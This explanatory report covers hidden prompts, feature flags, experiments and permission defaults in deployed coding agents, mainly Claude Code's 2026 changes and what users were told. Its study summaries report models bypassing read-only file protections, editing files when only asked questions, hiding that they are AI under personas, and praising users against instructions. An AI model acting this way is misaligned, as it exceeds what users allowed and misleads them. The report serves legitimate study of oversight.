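# Disclosure of Hidden Prompts, Settings and Experiments in Deployed AI Agents

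## What is hidden behavioral configuration in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages, to complete a task. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the software that supplies the model's instructions and tools, runs its actions and determines when to ask the user.

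An AI agent's behavioral configuration is all the instructions, defaults, remote settings and experiment assignments that the vendor controls and that change what the agent does without changing the model. It is hidden when neither the product nor its documentation shows it to the user, even if an expert could find it by inspecting the software.

Most of the documented cases concern Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, but that does not make Anthropic typical of vendors or uniquely at fault. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, takes its prompts from a server OpenAI controls, and the French company Mistral runs experiments on the prompts of its agent, Mistral Vibe.

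### From the keyboard to the command

Suppose a developer opens Claude Code in a terminal and types "fix this failing test".

Some of the configuration is set before the user types anything. The harness reads the settings files and sets a permission mode, which determines what the agent may do without asking. It also fetches feature flags, switches that the vendor can change remotely for some or all users without a new software release. According to Anthropic's product reference page *Environment variables*, some features are enabled only through these flags.

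When the developer presses Enter, the harness sends the model a system prompt ahead of the four-word request. The system prompt is the vendor's standing text instructions to the model. Working from a circulated snapshot of Claude Code's source, Barbaste and colleagues count 12 to 15 named sections in this prompt, on matters such as identity, tone and how to approach a task. The harness also sends descriptions of the available tools. One instruction is for the model to prefer dedicated tools over raw shell commands, so that the user can follow and review the work more easily.

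If the developer has switched on plan mode, in which the agent writes out what it intends to do and waits for approval before acting, the harness adds more text. In December 2025, the programmer Armin Ronacher reported in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* that the mode was mostly a short extra prompt, which told the model to make no edits and declared that it overrode all other instructions. The editing tools were still available. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, as of November 2026, describes a firmer restriction in which edits stay blocked until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks.

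The request also includes an effort level, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Users can change it, but the vendor sets the default. Anthropic reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it lowered the default from high to medium on March 4, 2026, and reversed the decision on April 7.

The model now replies with a request to use a tool. For example, after reading the test and editing a file, it asks to run `npm test` to check whether the fix worked. It cannot run anything itself. The harness checks the command against deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules. The first matching rule applies, so a narrow allow rule cannot override a broad deny rule.

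If no rule settles the matter, the permission mode does. In Manual mode the developer gets a permission prompt, a request to approve one specific action before the agent takes it. In an example Anthropic documents, the prompt shows the description "Run the test suite", the command itself and four possible answers: yes, yes and stop asking about this kind of command, yes and switch to auto mode, or no. The offer of auto mode is itself a piece of configuration, because the vendor decided that a request for approval should also let the developer give the agent more autonomy (how much an agent does without a person's approval).

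In auto mode, the developer usually sees no approval prompt. Instead, a second model, the classifier, reviews the command and either allows or blocks it. By default, it treats only the working directory and the repository's configured remote copies as trusted, though Anthropic lets organizations add trusted repositories, storage and domains. If the command is allowed, it runs and the harness returns the output to the agent's model. The cycle repeats until that model stops calling tools.

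The entries below describe Claude Code in the second half of 2026, except where they name another agent.

| Layer | Who can change it, and how fast | Can the user see it? | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Vendor, with a release; at any time in Codex, where a server delivers it | Not in ordinary use | Partly, by adding instructions |
| Tool descriptions | Vendor, with a release; other developers, for tools the user adds | Not in ordinary use | By denying the whole tool |
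| Mode-specific instructions | Vendor, with a release | The mode's name, not the text | By leaving the mode |
| Default reasoning effort | Vendor, by changing one value | Yes | Yes, with `/effort` |
| Permission rules and starting mode | User, project or organization, within the session or by the next one; vendor sets the fallback | Yes, in `/permissions` and the status bar | Yes, unless the organization forbids it |
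| Safety classifier | Vendor, partly on its own servers | Its rules, in `/permissions` | By adding trusted places or leaving auto mode |
| Feature flags | Vendor, remotely, often by the next session | Not normally | By refusing all flags, at the cost of some features |
| Experiment arm | Vendor, when a test starts or its split changes | Not normally | In Mistral Vibe, yes, since August 2026 |

### Whose instruction wins

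When the vendor's text conflicts with the user's, the vendor's usually takes priority. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a hierarchy in which the model should obey the system prompt first, then the user, and give the least weight to tool outputs, such as the contents of a web page. If a company builds on another developer's model, its prompts outrank its users' requests but not the developer's core rules.

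Vendors can rank some of their own instructions below the user's. Mistral Vibe's prompt, for example, sets out seven levels of priority. A few critical instructions rank above the user's, while Mistral's ordinary defaults rank below both the user's instructions and the project's own instruction files.

A ranking of texts is itself only text, which the model may not follow. Barbaste and colleagues found that the prompt text in another agent, OpenCode, states that the editing tool will fail on any file the model has not yet read, but the tool's source code has no such check. They call prompt text "a behavioral wish, not a mechanism". Permission rules differ because the harness enforces them whatever the model tries to do.

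Settings also have an order of precedence, with the vendor's choices last. Anthropic gives priority to the organization's managed settings, then to the command line, then to local, project and user settings. The built-in default for the permission mode applies only when nobody has chosen anything else. This order gives users a good deal of control in principle, but a default still governs everyone who never changes the setting. After Anthropic lowered the default effort level, it added startup notices and an effort selector, but most users stayed on medium.

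Anthropic also has a control that takes precedence over everything on this list. It can turn auto mode off from its servers, and a session whose settings call for auto mode then starts in Manual. In this case, the remote control makes the agent ask for approval more often. A vendor would want this power if it found a flaw in its classifier.

### Two effects on autonomy

Configuration can change what the agent may do without asking. On August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began to start in auto mode. Anthropic had announced the change a week earlier in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). For users who had set no other default, the same model given the same request now ran `npm test` without asking for permission. Later versions extended this default to interactive sessions on every plan. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the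 user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and a vendor could also change the agent's behavior by raising or lowering those thresholds.

Auto mode also nudges the model to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. A list of permissions would not show this, because asking a clarifying question is not a permission.

Configuration can also change what the user sees before saying yes. A plan may run to two pages or to ten lines, and in March 2026 a test in Claude Code varied just that. On April 16 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and most final responses at 100. The aim was to make a wordy model terser. Anthropic withdrew the line four days later, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance. The permission rules had not moved, but a developer following the work would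 have had less explanation to go on. (Shorter is not always worse for a reader, of course. A long plan that nobody finishes protects nobody.)

Both effects matter for supervision, which is a user's ability to foresee, check, stop and correct what an agent does. The change to what the user sees is easier to overlook because the agent still asks for approval as often as before.

### Why two users can have different agents

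An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions of a product, called experiment arms, and compares the results. To make the assignment random across users but stable for each user, the test uses a hash, a function that turns any input into a random-looking number and always gives the same number for the same input.

GrowthBook makes the software that handles experiments in Mistral Vibe, and its name appears on an off switch for flags in Claude Code. The company explains that its software assigns a user to an arm of an experiment by combining an attribute, such as the user's ID, with the experiment's seed and hashing the two into a number between 0 and 1. Each arm covers a range. In an even split, arm A might cover everything below 0.5 and arm B the rest, so a user whose number is 0.49 gets arm A in every session. If the vendor changes the split to 40/60, the boundary falls to 0.4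 and that user moves to arm B without installing an update.

Because each experiment has its own seed, a user's assignment in one test doesn't predict their assignment in another. Spotify's *Feature Flags*, a guide to the same technique, describes teams that run dozens of experiments at once. With *n* independent two-arm tests, a product has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible versions. Ten tests give 1,024 versions, and if every test splits all users evenly, two users chosen at random have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching on all ten. In practice the numbers are less extreme, because many tests include only some users and companies keep some tests from overlapping.

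Two people with the same version and the same subscription can have different agents because vendors run experiments and roll features out gradually. In September 2026 Anthropic warned that the first session after an installation could start in Manual mode on a plan that otherwise started in auto mode, because the agent had not yet received its feature flags. Turning off telemetry also stopped the agent from fetching flags, so a user who objected to data collection could end up with an agent that behaved differently.

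Even vendors can lose track of which configuration their users are getting. Three separate changes caused the problems that Claude Code users complained about in the spring of 2026, and each change reached a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. Anthropic could not reproduce the problems at first, partly because an unrelated internal experiment made one of the bugs harder to find. Developers have much less information than the vendor when they try to explain a problem by comparing notes with a colleague.

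### How hidden is hidden?

Some configuration is visible to users. Claude Code shows the permission mode in its status bar and displays a notice the first time the built-in default starts a session in auto mode.

Experts can discover other parts of the configuration. Ronacher learned what plan mode does by examining the software. Barbaste and colleagues found that Claude Code's source still contained numerical word limits like those of April, but only as an A/B experiment in builds used by Anthropic's own staff. Builds for outside users had general advice about length instead. Configuration that experts can discover still counts as hidden because ordinary users have no realistic way to learn about it.

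The rest exists only on the vendor's servers. An expert may be able to see that a flag is on, but not why it is on, who else has it, what the experiment measures or what the results are. Anthropic has also begun to move the classifier's reviews onto its servers, where an expert reading the software on a laptop cannot see how the classifier reached its verdict. Codex's prompts arrive on the user's machine as data, so an expert can read the current version, but OpenAI can replace it at any time. Barbaste and colleagues see vendors moving policy from prompt text into configuration. If that continues, outsiders will probably learn less from inspection than they do now.

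### Four things "disclosure" can mean

Most vendors keep their prompts confidential, but xAI publishes those of its chatbot Grok, which let Neumann and colleagues trace how Grok's instructions changed within a single week of July 2025. Reading a prompt does not always reveal its effect. Anthropic tested its 25-word limit for several weeks and found no harm, so a user who read the line on the day it shipped could hardly have predicted the loss in coding quality. But publication would have let outsiders run their own tests.

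Describing what a configuration does is different from publishing its text. Anthropic explains what its agent may do without asking in each permission mode, and most people will learn more from that than from a prompt with a dozen sections, but they have to trust that the vendor's description is accurate.

A company can give notice of a change with or without either of these. Anthropic announced the August switch to auto mode in advance, explained it at length and put a notice in the product. In May 2026, Mistral gave notice of its first prompt experiment in one changelog line, which *pypi mistral-vibe 2.10.0* reproduces. The line doesn't identify the prompts being tested or the users who would get them. By August, according to *pypi mistral-vibe 2.24.0*, a user's own settings overrode the experiment's assignment, though this is useful only to people who know about the experiment.

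Finally, a vendor can disclose its configuration only to an auditor or regulator, who has the skill to check the vendor's claims. This suits configuration that would lose its value if published, such as instructions that help a model resist attack. Neumann and colleagues note that some governments already require vendors to disclose system prompts for compliance purposes.

The question is whether vendors should have to disclose the parts of an agent's configuration that change how far it acts on its own or how well its user can check it. If so, the next question is which of these four kinds of disclosure they should have to make for each layer.

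## How does configuration change what an agent does on its own?

A duty to disclose a setting makes sense only if the setting affects what the agent does. A vendor can tell the model to keep working or to ask the user first, limit how much it explains, make it plan before acting, change what it may do without approval, change how long it reasons, or replace the model. Some of these changes work through software and others only through prompt text.

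### Carry on, or stop and ask

A persistence instruction is a line of prompt text that discourages the model from handing work back to the user. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide for developers building on the company's current models, includes this one: "Bias towards action, and persist until you've completed the task the user asked for." It corrects a habit of GPT-6.2 Astra, which, according to OpenAI, may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear.

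Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives developers sample instructions for making Claude more active ("By default, implement changes rather than only suggesting them") or more hesitant ("Do not jump into implementation or change files unless clearly instructed to make changes"). Suppose a user who sees neither instruction asks, "can you suggest some changes to this function?" Claude will probably rewrite the function if the system prompt contains the first instruction, while the same model should only list suggestions if it contains the second.

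Vendors have differed in how strongly they push agents to act without asking the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, from August 2025, includes a sample prompt with the line "Do not ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions". The sample text for GPT-6.2 is more careful and has the model stop before irreversible or destructive actions, among other cases. The older guide also quotes a line from the code editor Cursor: "you should almost never ask the user whether to proceed with a plan". Cursor's reason was that its editor shows the agent's edits as proposals, which the user can reject. This is reasonable if users do review the edits, but it means they check the work after it is done instead of before it starts.

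Research on clarifying questions suggests that many models ask too seldom even without such a line. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tests models on a version of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, with details missing from the task descriptions. It reports that models struggled to tell complete descriptions from incomplete ones, but that when they did interact with the user, performance improved by up to 74% over working alone. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarizes related work, including a test in which all ten models tended to ask too little, more so as the conversation got longer, and another in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

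Asking for missing information is only part of the difficulty. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user started with incomplete instructions and revealed the rest step by step, which roughly halved the success rates of the strongest models. Most of the remaining failures happened because the agents wrote bugs or forgot requirements they had already heard, not because they failed to get information from the user. None of these studies added or removed a persistence instruction, so they show why one might matter but not how much it does.

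### Limits on explanation

Anthropic's recent models may skip the summary after a tool call and go straight to the next action. Anthropic suggests that developers who want more visibility use the instruction "After completing a task that involves tool use, provide a quick summary". Claude Fable 5.1 writes fewer updates while it works than its predecessors did, and Anthropic advises developers to remove any instruction that tells it to keep those updates brief.

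Cursor found GPT-5's status updates and summaries disruptive, so it set the model's verbosity to low while asking for more readable code. OpenAI's sample text for GPT-6.2 is written for an interface that collapses progress updates once the final answer appears, so many users will read only the final answer. The best-known limit on how much a model writes is Anthropic's 25-word cap of April 2026.

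### Plan mode, step by step

Claude Code's plan mode relies on both prompt text and software. In the version Ronacher examined in December 2025, the user could switch the mode on, and the model could do so with a tool. The harness then added text that banned edits to anything except the plan itself and set out four phases: read the code and ask questions, design an approach, review it against what the user wants, and write the final plan. Reminders that the session was read-only appeared repeatedly as the work went on.

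The model wrote the plan into an ordinary text file, apparently with the same editing tool it would use on the user's code. It then called another tool to leave plan mode. The harness read the file from disk and asked the user to approve the plan. After the user approved it, the agent worked from it.

Ronacher concluded that a user could have got similar behavior by pasting in similar text, except for the approval screen, which only the harness could bring up. So in December 2025 the software guaranteed that the user would see a request for approval, but until that request appeared, the model was kept from editing files only by following its instructions.

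The prompt also shaped the plan that the user was approving. In it, Anthropic told the agent to "Include only your recommended approach, not all alternatives" and to keep the plan short enough to scan quickly. Both instructions are sensible, since few people want to read about rejected designs. But a user who approves such a plan may not know that the agent weighed other options, or that Anthropic told it to leave them out.

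By November 2026 the software itself blocked edits during planning in most sessions. The agent could still run shell commands to explore the project, and Anthropic documents three ways of handling them. Where auto mode is available, the classifier reviews these commands by default and the user sees no prompt. Where auto mode is unavailable or the user has turned it off for planning, the user must approve any command outside a built-in read-only set. In terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks, the commands run without classifier review or user approval.

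Approving the plan can also give the agent more freedom. On the approval screen, the user can accept the plan and switch the session to auto mode, or choose to approve each edit. Shift+Tab, the keyboard shortcut for leaving plan mode, approves the plan if the approval screen is open. A user who knows only that plan mode "waits for approval" would be unaware of most of this.

### Permission defaults

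Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) said that, by default at the time, "every file write and bash command asks for approval". (Bash is the program that runs typed commands.) Anthropic has since made auto mode the default, and this change takes effect regardless of how well the model follows instructions.

The default can also depend on how someone starts the agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code starts in Manual mode instead of auto mode when a script runs it with nobody present, and the harness then denies any action that would need approval unless the developer has arranged for it. In earlier versions, such a run could start in auto mode if it did not fetch feature flags.

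Leaving permission decisions to prompt text is less reliable. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) studied agents that operate phone apps and must answer permission pop-ups. One added line read "Before granting any permission, ask yourself: does my current task actually require this?" A longer version that broke the decision into steps nearly eliminated grants at the upper three of the study's four levels for every model. However, agents given this version also granted far fewer permissions at the lowest level, and none of the tested prompts worked equally well for all models and tasks.

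### Reasoning effort and the choice of model

OpenAI says GPT-5's effort setting controls "how hard the model thinks and how willingly it calls tools". It advises developers to raise the setting for fewer clarifying questions and lower it for less exploration. A vendor that changes the default effort to save time or money may therefore unintentionally change how much the agent does on its own.

Developers can also use the prompt to try to reduce how much a model thinks, as in Anthropic's sample line "When in doubt, respond directly." But in Anthropic's tests, with effort set to medium or above, Claude Fable 5.2 still thought when told to answer without deliberating, so the company tells developers to lower the effort setting instead.

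The same text can affect two models differently, and the vendor usually picks the default model, although changing the model falls outside behavioral configuration as defined here. Cursor's prompt for older models included "Be THOROUGH when gathering information." GPT-5 was already thorough, and that part of the prompt often led it to make repeated, needless searches on small tasks, so Cursor softened the wording.

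Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, measured such differences directly. They took 100 real Claude Code sessions, cut each one partway through, and had three other models continue the work with a simulated user. In one test the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. GPT-5.6 Terra responded by changing files in 6 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. (The count includes edits to comments and notes, which a user might not mind.)

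In another test, the agent needed to change a read-only file. With no rule about such files, each of the three models got around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. Lim and Neo then repeated the sessions with a rule in the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got around the protection under this rule, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions.

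This is unusually direct evidence that a short text can change what an agent does without approval, because the models and sessions stayed the same. The rule came from a project, not a vendor, but it reached the model as text, as a vendor's would. The main weakness is that one small DeepSeek model played the user, simulated the tools and judged the results.

### Same model, different harness

Most experiments that hold the model fixed measure whether the agent solves the task and what it costs, not what the agent does on its own. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two configurations of one harness. The control gave the model the whole conversation in order. The alternative shortened old tool results as the model's working space filled up, and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. On 169 tasks, with a deliberately small working space and a limit of eight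 minutes per attempt, complete solutions rose from 43 with the control to 72 with the alternative. The alternative also helped three other models without retuning.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of one harness, the open-source coding agent Qwen Code, on the same 50 tasks with the same model. The share of solved tasks did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) and tool calls. Some releases made the agent worse, and in the concrete examples the paper documents, the project's automated tests had failed to catch the problem.

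Estimates of how much the harness matters vary widely. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that token cost differed 40-fold between harnesses, but the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 percentage points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites earlier comparisons with spreads of 23.8 and 27.4 points. It also cites one in which five harnesses differed by only 4.9 points while twelve models differed by 16.8, though most of those results came from single runs, so chance may explain some of the differences. *What Does a Harness Buy?* also found that a harness that helps one model can hurt another.

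An agent's success rate could rise without the agent becoming more autonomous, if it still asked for approval just as often. The doubling of tool calls in Qwen Code is closer to an increase in autonomy, because the agent did about twice as much between the request and the result. A user who wanted to check the work also had more to read.

### An agent audited against its own prompt

Checking whether an agent follows its system prompt requires both the prompt and the complete transcripts. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that guided young adults through four days of reflection on their careers. The chatbot only talked, so it was not strictly an AI agent, but a system prompt governed it in the same way.

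The chatbot came from a randomized trial that ran twice in 2025, the second time with a rewritten prompt. Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 turns from both runs, about half of which were written by participants. Two people coded a sample by hand, and the full set was then labeled by language models whose labels agreed well enough with theirs.

| Instruction | Run | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|
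| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Second | 72% of replies complied |
| Follow the scripted ending | Second | 98% of sessions complied |
| Ask one question at a time | First | 39% of turns demanded two or more answers |
| Get at least 15 responses per session | First | 7% of sessions reached 15 |
| Do not automatically validate what the user says | Second | 51.7% of turns contained praise or reassurance |
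| Ask gently challenging questions | Second | 1.2% of turns contained a challenge |

The praise figure includes brief openers such as "Great". Without them, the chatbot still praised people in about a third of its turns. Under the first prompt, which did not ask for challenges, the challenge rate was 1.1%. Adding an instruction to challenge made practically no difference.

The chatbot followed some of the rules that were easy to check from the transcript and none that were harder to check. It kept to the length limit less often as a session went on, in 82% of early replies but 62% of those after the fifteenth turn. Compliance also varied between participants. Under the same prompt, the chatbot praised one participant in a quarter of its turns and another in three quarters.

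Nepal and colleagues studied one 2025 model on one topic, and the participants differed between prompts. Their human coders also agreed least on what counted as a challenge. Newer models may follow instructions about manner better. Still, someone who had read the second prompt would have expected a partner that rarely gave praise and questioned people's plans, and most participants got nothing like that.

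The prompt also would not have revealed everything the chatbot did. The script told it to get participants to settle on a goal or a next step, and when they hesitated, it usually asked again. Participants who were asked to decide most often ended the study with more doubt about their plans. This is only a correlation, and indecisive people would be asked more often anyway.

Users can learn from a published prompt what the vendor asked for, but not how the agent behaves. Anthropic says that a sample prompt on payments "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything", and it recommends that a person approve every call to a tool that can move money. Still, the prompt can help explain behavior. Nepal and colleagues could have counted the missing challenges without it, but they needed it to know that the designers had asked for challenges.

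### Personas and the admission of being an AI

A prompt can also have effects that aren't written in it. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems admit to being AI when a user asks. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, asked six text models 20 versions of the question under 35 system prompts, running each combination ten times. They counted evasive answers as failures to disclose.

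Most of the models admitted being an AI almost every time when the prompt told them only to be a helpful assistant. Adding a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, cut the rate to under 50% in most of them, even though the prompt didn't mention hiding anything. An instruction to stay in character lowered it further. When the prompt told the models not to say they were AIs, the rate fell below 1.5% in every text model.

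The researchers then put an opposing rule at the start of the prompt: "Always disclose you are AI when asked." Disclosure stayed below 25% when the prompt also contained the order to conceal. Someone who read only the disclosure rule would have wrongly expected it to be followed. The tests used single questions in English, so they don't show what happens when a user keeps asking.

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) found a similar drop in 19,200 responses from 16 open models given professional roles. In an experiment with a neurosurgeon persona, explicitly permitting the model to describe itself truthfully restored much more disclosure than a general instruction to be honest. It is hard to predict which small differences in wording will have large effects.

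### Which effects are measured

Permission defaults have the most certain effect on autonomy, since the harness enforces them. Explicit prohibitions can also have a large effect, but Lim and Neo's results show that the effect depends on the model. There is also good evidence that length limits and personas in the configuration change what users can learn from an agent.

The evidence is weakest for the instructions that aim most directly at autonomy. Support for persistence instructions comes from vendors' advice and from Cursor's report, without figures, that its prompt improved longer tasks. The claim that higher effort means fewer questions also comes from a vendor's guide. The only evidence on the text of plan mode is Ronacher's impression, from limited testing, that the agent used its tools in much the same way with or without it. Limits on explanation certainly shorten what the user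 reads, but that doesn't show whether users then miss more mistakes.

A simple, direct test would be to give the same model the same tasks with and without the persistence line, and count the questions it asks and the unrequested actions it takes. Vendors that already run A/B tests on their prompts could do this with real users, and some may already have the answer.

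## What have vendors changed, and what were users told?

Anthropic ran one such experiment in March 2026, although it varied plan length, not persistence. This is one of the few cases where outsiders learned what a vendor had changed.

### The forty-line plan

The test changed how Claude Code wrote plans in plan mode. Several arms made the plans shorter, and the strictest capped them at 40 lines. One developer was in that arm, along with a few thousand other users. Anthropic hadn't told them about the test, so they could see only that their plans had become terse.

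The developer found the test by examining the software and wrote a blog post about it. On March 14 the post reached Hacker News, a forum for programmers, under the title *Please do not A/B test my workflow* (ramoz, 2026). An Anthropic engineer who had run the test replied there. The engineer had hypothesized that shorter plans would make people hit their rate limits (caps on usage in a given period) less often, with results about as good. Early data showed little effect on rate limits, so the engineer ended the test. The developer later removed the technical details from the post and softened it.

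The reply was relatively quick and specific, but it gave a result only for rate limits. A plan is also the document that the user approves, and nobody has reported whether people who got 40-line plans approved more bad ones or read more carefully because there was less to read.

Readers of ramoz's post disagreed about how much the test mattered. One thought the comparison with Meta's experiments on its users was "a little much" and saw nothing inherently wrong with A/B testing, but still objected to a test that made the model much less effective. Another answered that language models are a special case because their results are already so hard to reproduce. A developer whose plans suddenly get worse has to consider the wording of the request, the model and chance, and an unannounced test adds another possible cause.

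### Three changes and one complaint

On April 23, 2026, after weeks of complaints that Claude Code had got worse, Anthropic published an engineering postmortem in which it traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | Whom it reached | What users were told at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 who kept the default | A dialog in the product explained it |
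| Bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Users of the same models, in sessions left idle for over an hour | Nothing about the bug, which Anthropic had not yet found |
| Limit of 25 words between tool calls | April 16 to April 20 | Users of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 | Nothing in the release notes |

Anthropic told users about the lower effort level. It showed a dialog that let them opt out, then displayed the effort level the first few times they opened the program. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, wrote that the company tries to avoid changing settings on users' behalf. Before the change, some users had found that Opus 4.6 thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen, and in Anthropic's own tests medium effort was only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks.

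Some people missed the notice even though it appeared in a dialog, which is direct but easy to click through. One user replied to bcherny that they learned of the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day of work.

Some subscribers may have stayed on medium effort for a while after April 7, longer than the postmortem suggests. The entry for that date in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the public release notes for Claude Code, records the return to high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who pay by usage or connect through a cloud provider. It doesn't mention the individual Pro and Max plans. By April 23 the company was reporting high effort or above as the default for everyone.

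The bug came from a change meant to save time and money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once. Instead it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent kept working, in Anthropic's words, "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing." Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug also stopped the caching that keeps long sessions cheap from working properly, which is probably why some people reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

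The word limit made results worse in combination with other changes to the system prompt. Anthropic found the 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by ablation, which means removing lines from the prompt to see what each one does.

### Why nobody could tell what was wrong

According to Anthropic's dates, the lower default effort setting and the bug overlapped for twelve days. During that time, someone who had set effort to high but left a session idle could run into the bug, while a colleague using the same model who had never changed the setting or left a session idle would get the lower default. Both might complain that the agent seemed less intelligent, but they would need different fixes.

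From April 10 to 16, none of the three changes was active, at least for users whose effort setting was back to high. The word limit then shipped on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so anyone who noticed a difference that day had good reason to attribute it to the model.

Anthropic's engineers also had trouble finding the bug, and took over a week to identify its cause. At first the complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback. The internal experiment hindered the search, and an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public build. The faulty code had passed human review, automated review and several layers of tests. According to its changelog, Anthropic also fixed a fault on March 6 that had left some feature flags stuck at old values from one session to the next, so a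 user could have been running on a setting that the company had already changed.

Users tried to work out for themselves what had changed. Stella Laurenzo, an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from researching first to editing first and was reasoning less. The move to editing first matters for autonomy because an agent that edits before reading much acts on less information, whatever its permissions.

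Cherny's answer to the analysis brought up yet another change. Claude Code had begun to hide the model's reasoning from the interface, on the ground that most people don't look at it. bcherny called this "a UI-only change" that left the reasoning itself alone. But it also kept the reasoning out of the transcripts on the user's own machine, so anyone who measured reasoning from those files would have found a drop even if the model was thinking as much as ever. In other words, a change to what users could see had spoiled their evidence about what else had changed. (Cherny also said that a February change had let the model decide for itself how long to think, so there may have been a real drop mixed in with the apparent one.)

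Users disagreed about whether hiding Claude's reasoning makes it harder to supervise. One told bcherny that they watch the reasoning and stop Claude when it heads in the wrong direction. Others in the thread said that written reasoning is a poor guide, and quoted Anthropic research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one. I think both sides have a point. Incomplete reasoning can still reveal that the agent has misread the request, and one commenter used it to spot instructions they had forgotten to give. Anthropic did list this change in the changelog on April 1, along with the setting that restores reasoning summaries.

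### How Anthropic replied, and what it promised

Anthropic published its postmortem late. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company had initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Executives then attributed the problems to changes made for speed and in response to feedback about token use, and said the public changelog had covered both. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent, telling Nolan that the postmortem documented the causes in full.

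Many users suspected that Anthropic made the changes because it was short of computing power. Anthropic acknowledged to Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it says it never intentionally degrades its models. The public evidence doesn't show whether a shortage motivated the changes, because lowering effort and reducing the computation idle sessions need would save computing power and also make the product faster, which is the reason Anthropic gave.

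It is also unclear how much worse the agent got, because the reported figures cannot be converted into one another. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, reported a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, on a measure that combined defects, security problems and completed tasks. Anthropic's 3% figure covers one prompt change on one evaluation. Nolan also cites the testing company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1, but that is a comparison between models and provides little evidence about configuration.

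Anthropic promised the following:

- More of its staff will use the exact public build of Claude Code.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, with continued ablations.
- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and changes meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might cost intelligence will get a trial period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout.
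- The company will improve its internal code review tool and release the improved version to customers.
- A new account on X, @ClaudeDevs, and threads on GitHub will explain product decisions.

It also reset all subscribers' usage limits. Most of this is sensible quality control. Only the last promise is about telling users anything, and it covers explaining decisions in depth, not announcing each prompt change. One commenter quoted by InfoQ had asked for such announcements: "At least tell users when the system prompt has changed."

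The postmortem did not cover two complaints. Users on Reddit said that Claude Code handed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that only the verbose logs showed it. One of them pointed out that in an automated pipeline, a drop in quality can go unnoticed until several tasks later. Another user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic had withdrawn the 25-word limit. InfoQ treats this as a sign that the revert was incomplete, but the quoted wording ("short and concise") is general advice, not the 25-word limit. Barbaste and colleagues found similar advice in the public builds too.

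### What did make the release notes

Anthropic did not mention the word limit in its changelog on April 16, the day the limit shipped. The same changelog listed changes as minor as naming plan files after the user's prompt and suggesting a correction when the user mistypes a command.

Changes to permissions, by contrast, appear again and again. On March 7 and March 10 Anthropic listed, by name, more shell commands that the agent could run without asking. On April 1 it took two commands off the list for privacy reasons. On April 16 it stopped asking about certain read-only commands. These are small steps toward or away from autonomy, and a user who read the notes could have followed all of them. (How many users read them is another matter. A single release can have more than fifty entries.)

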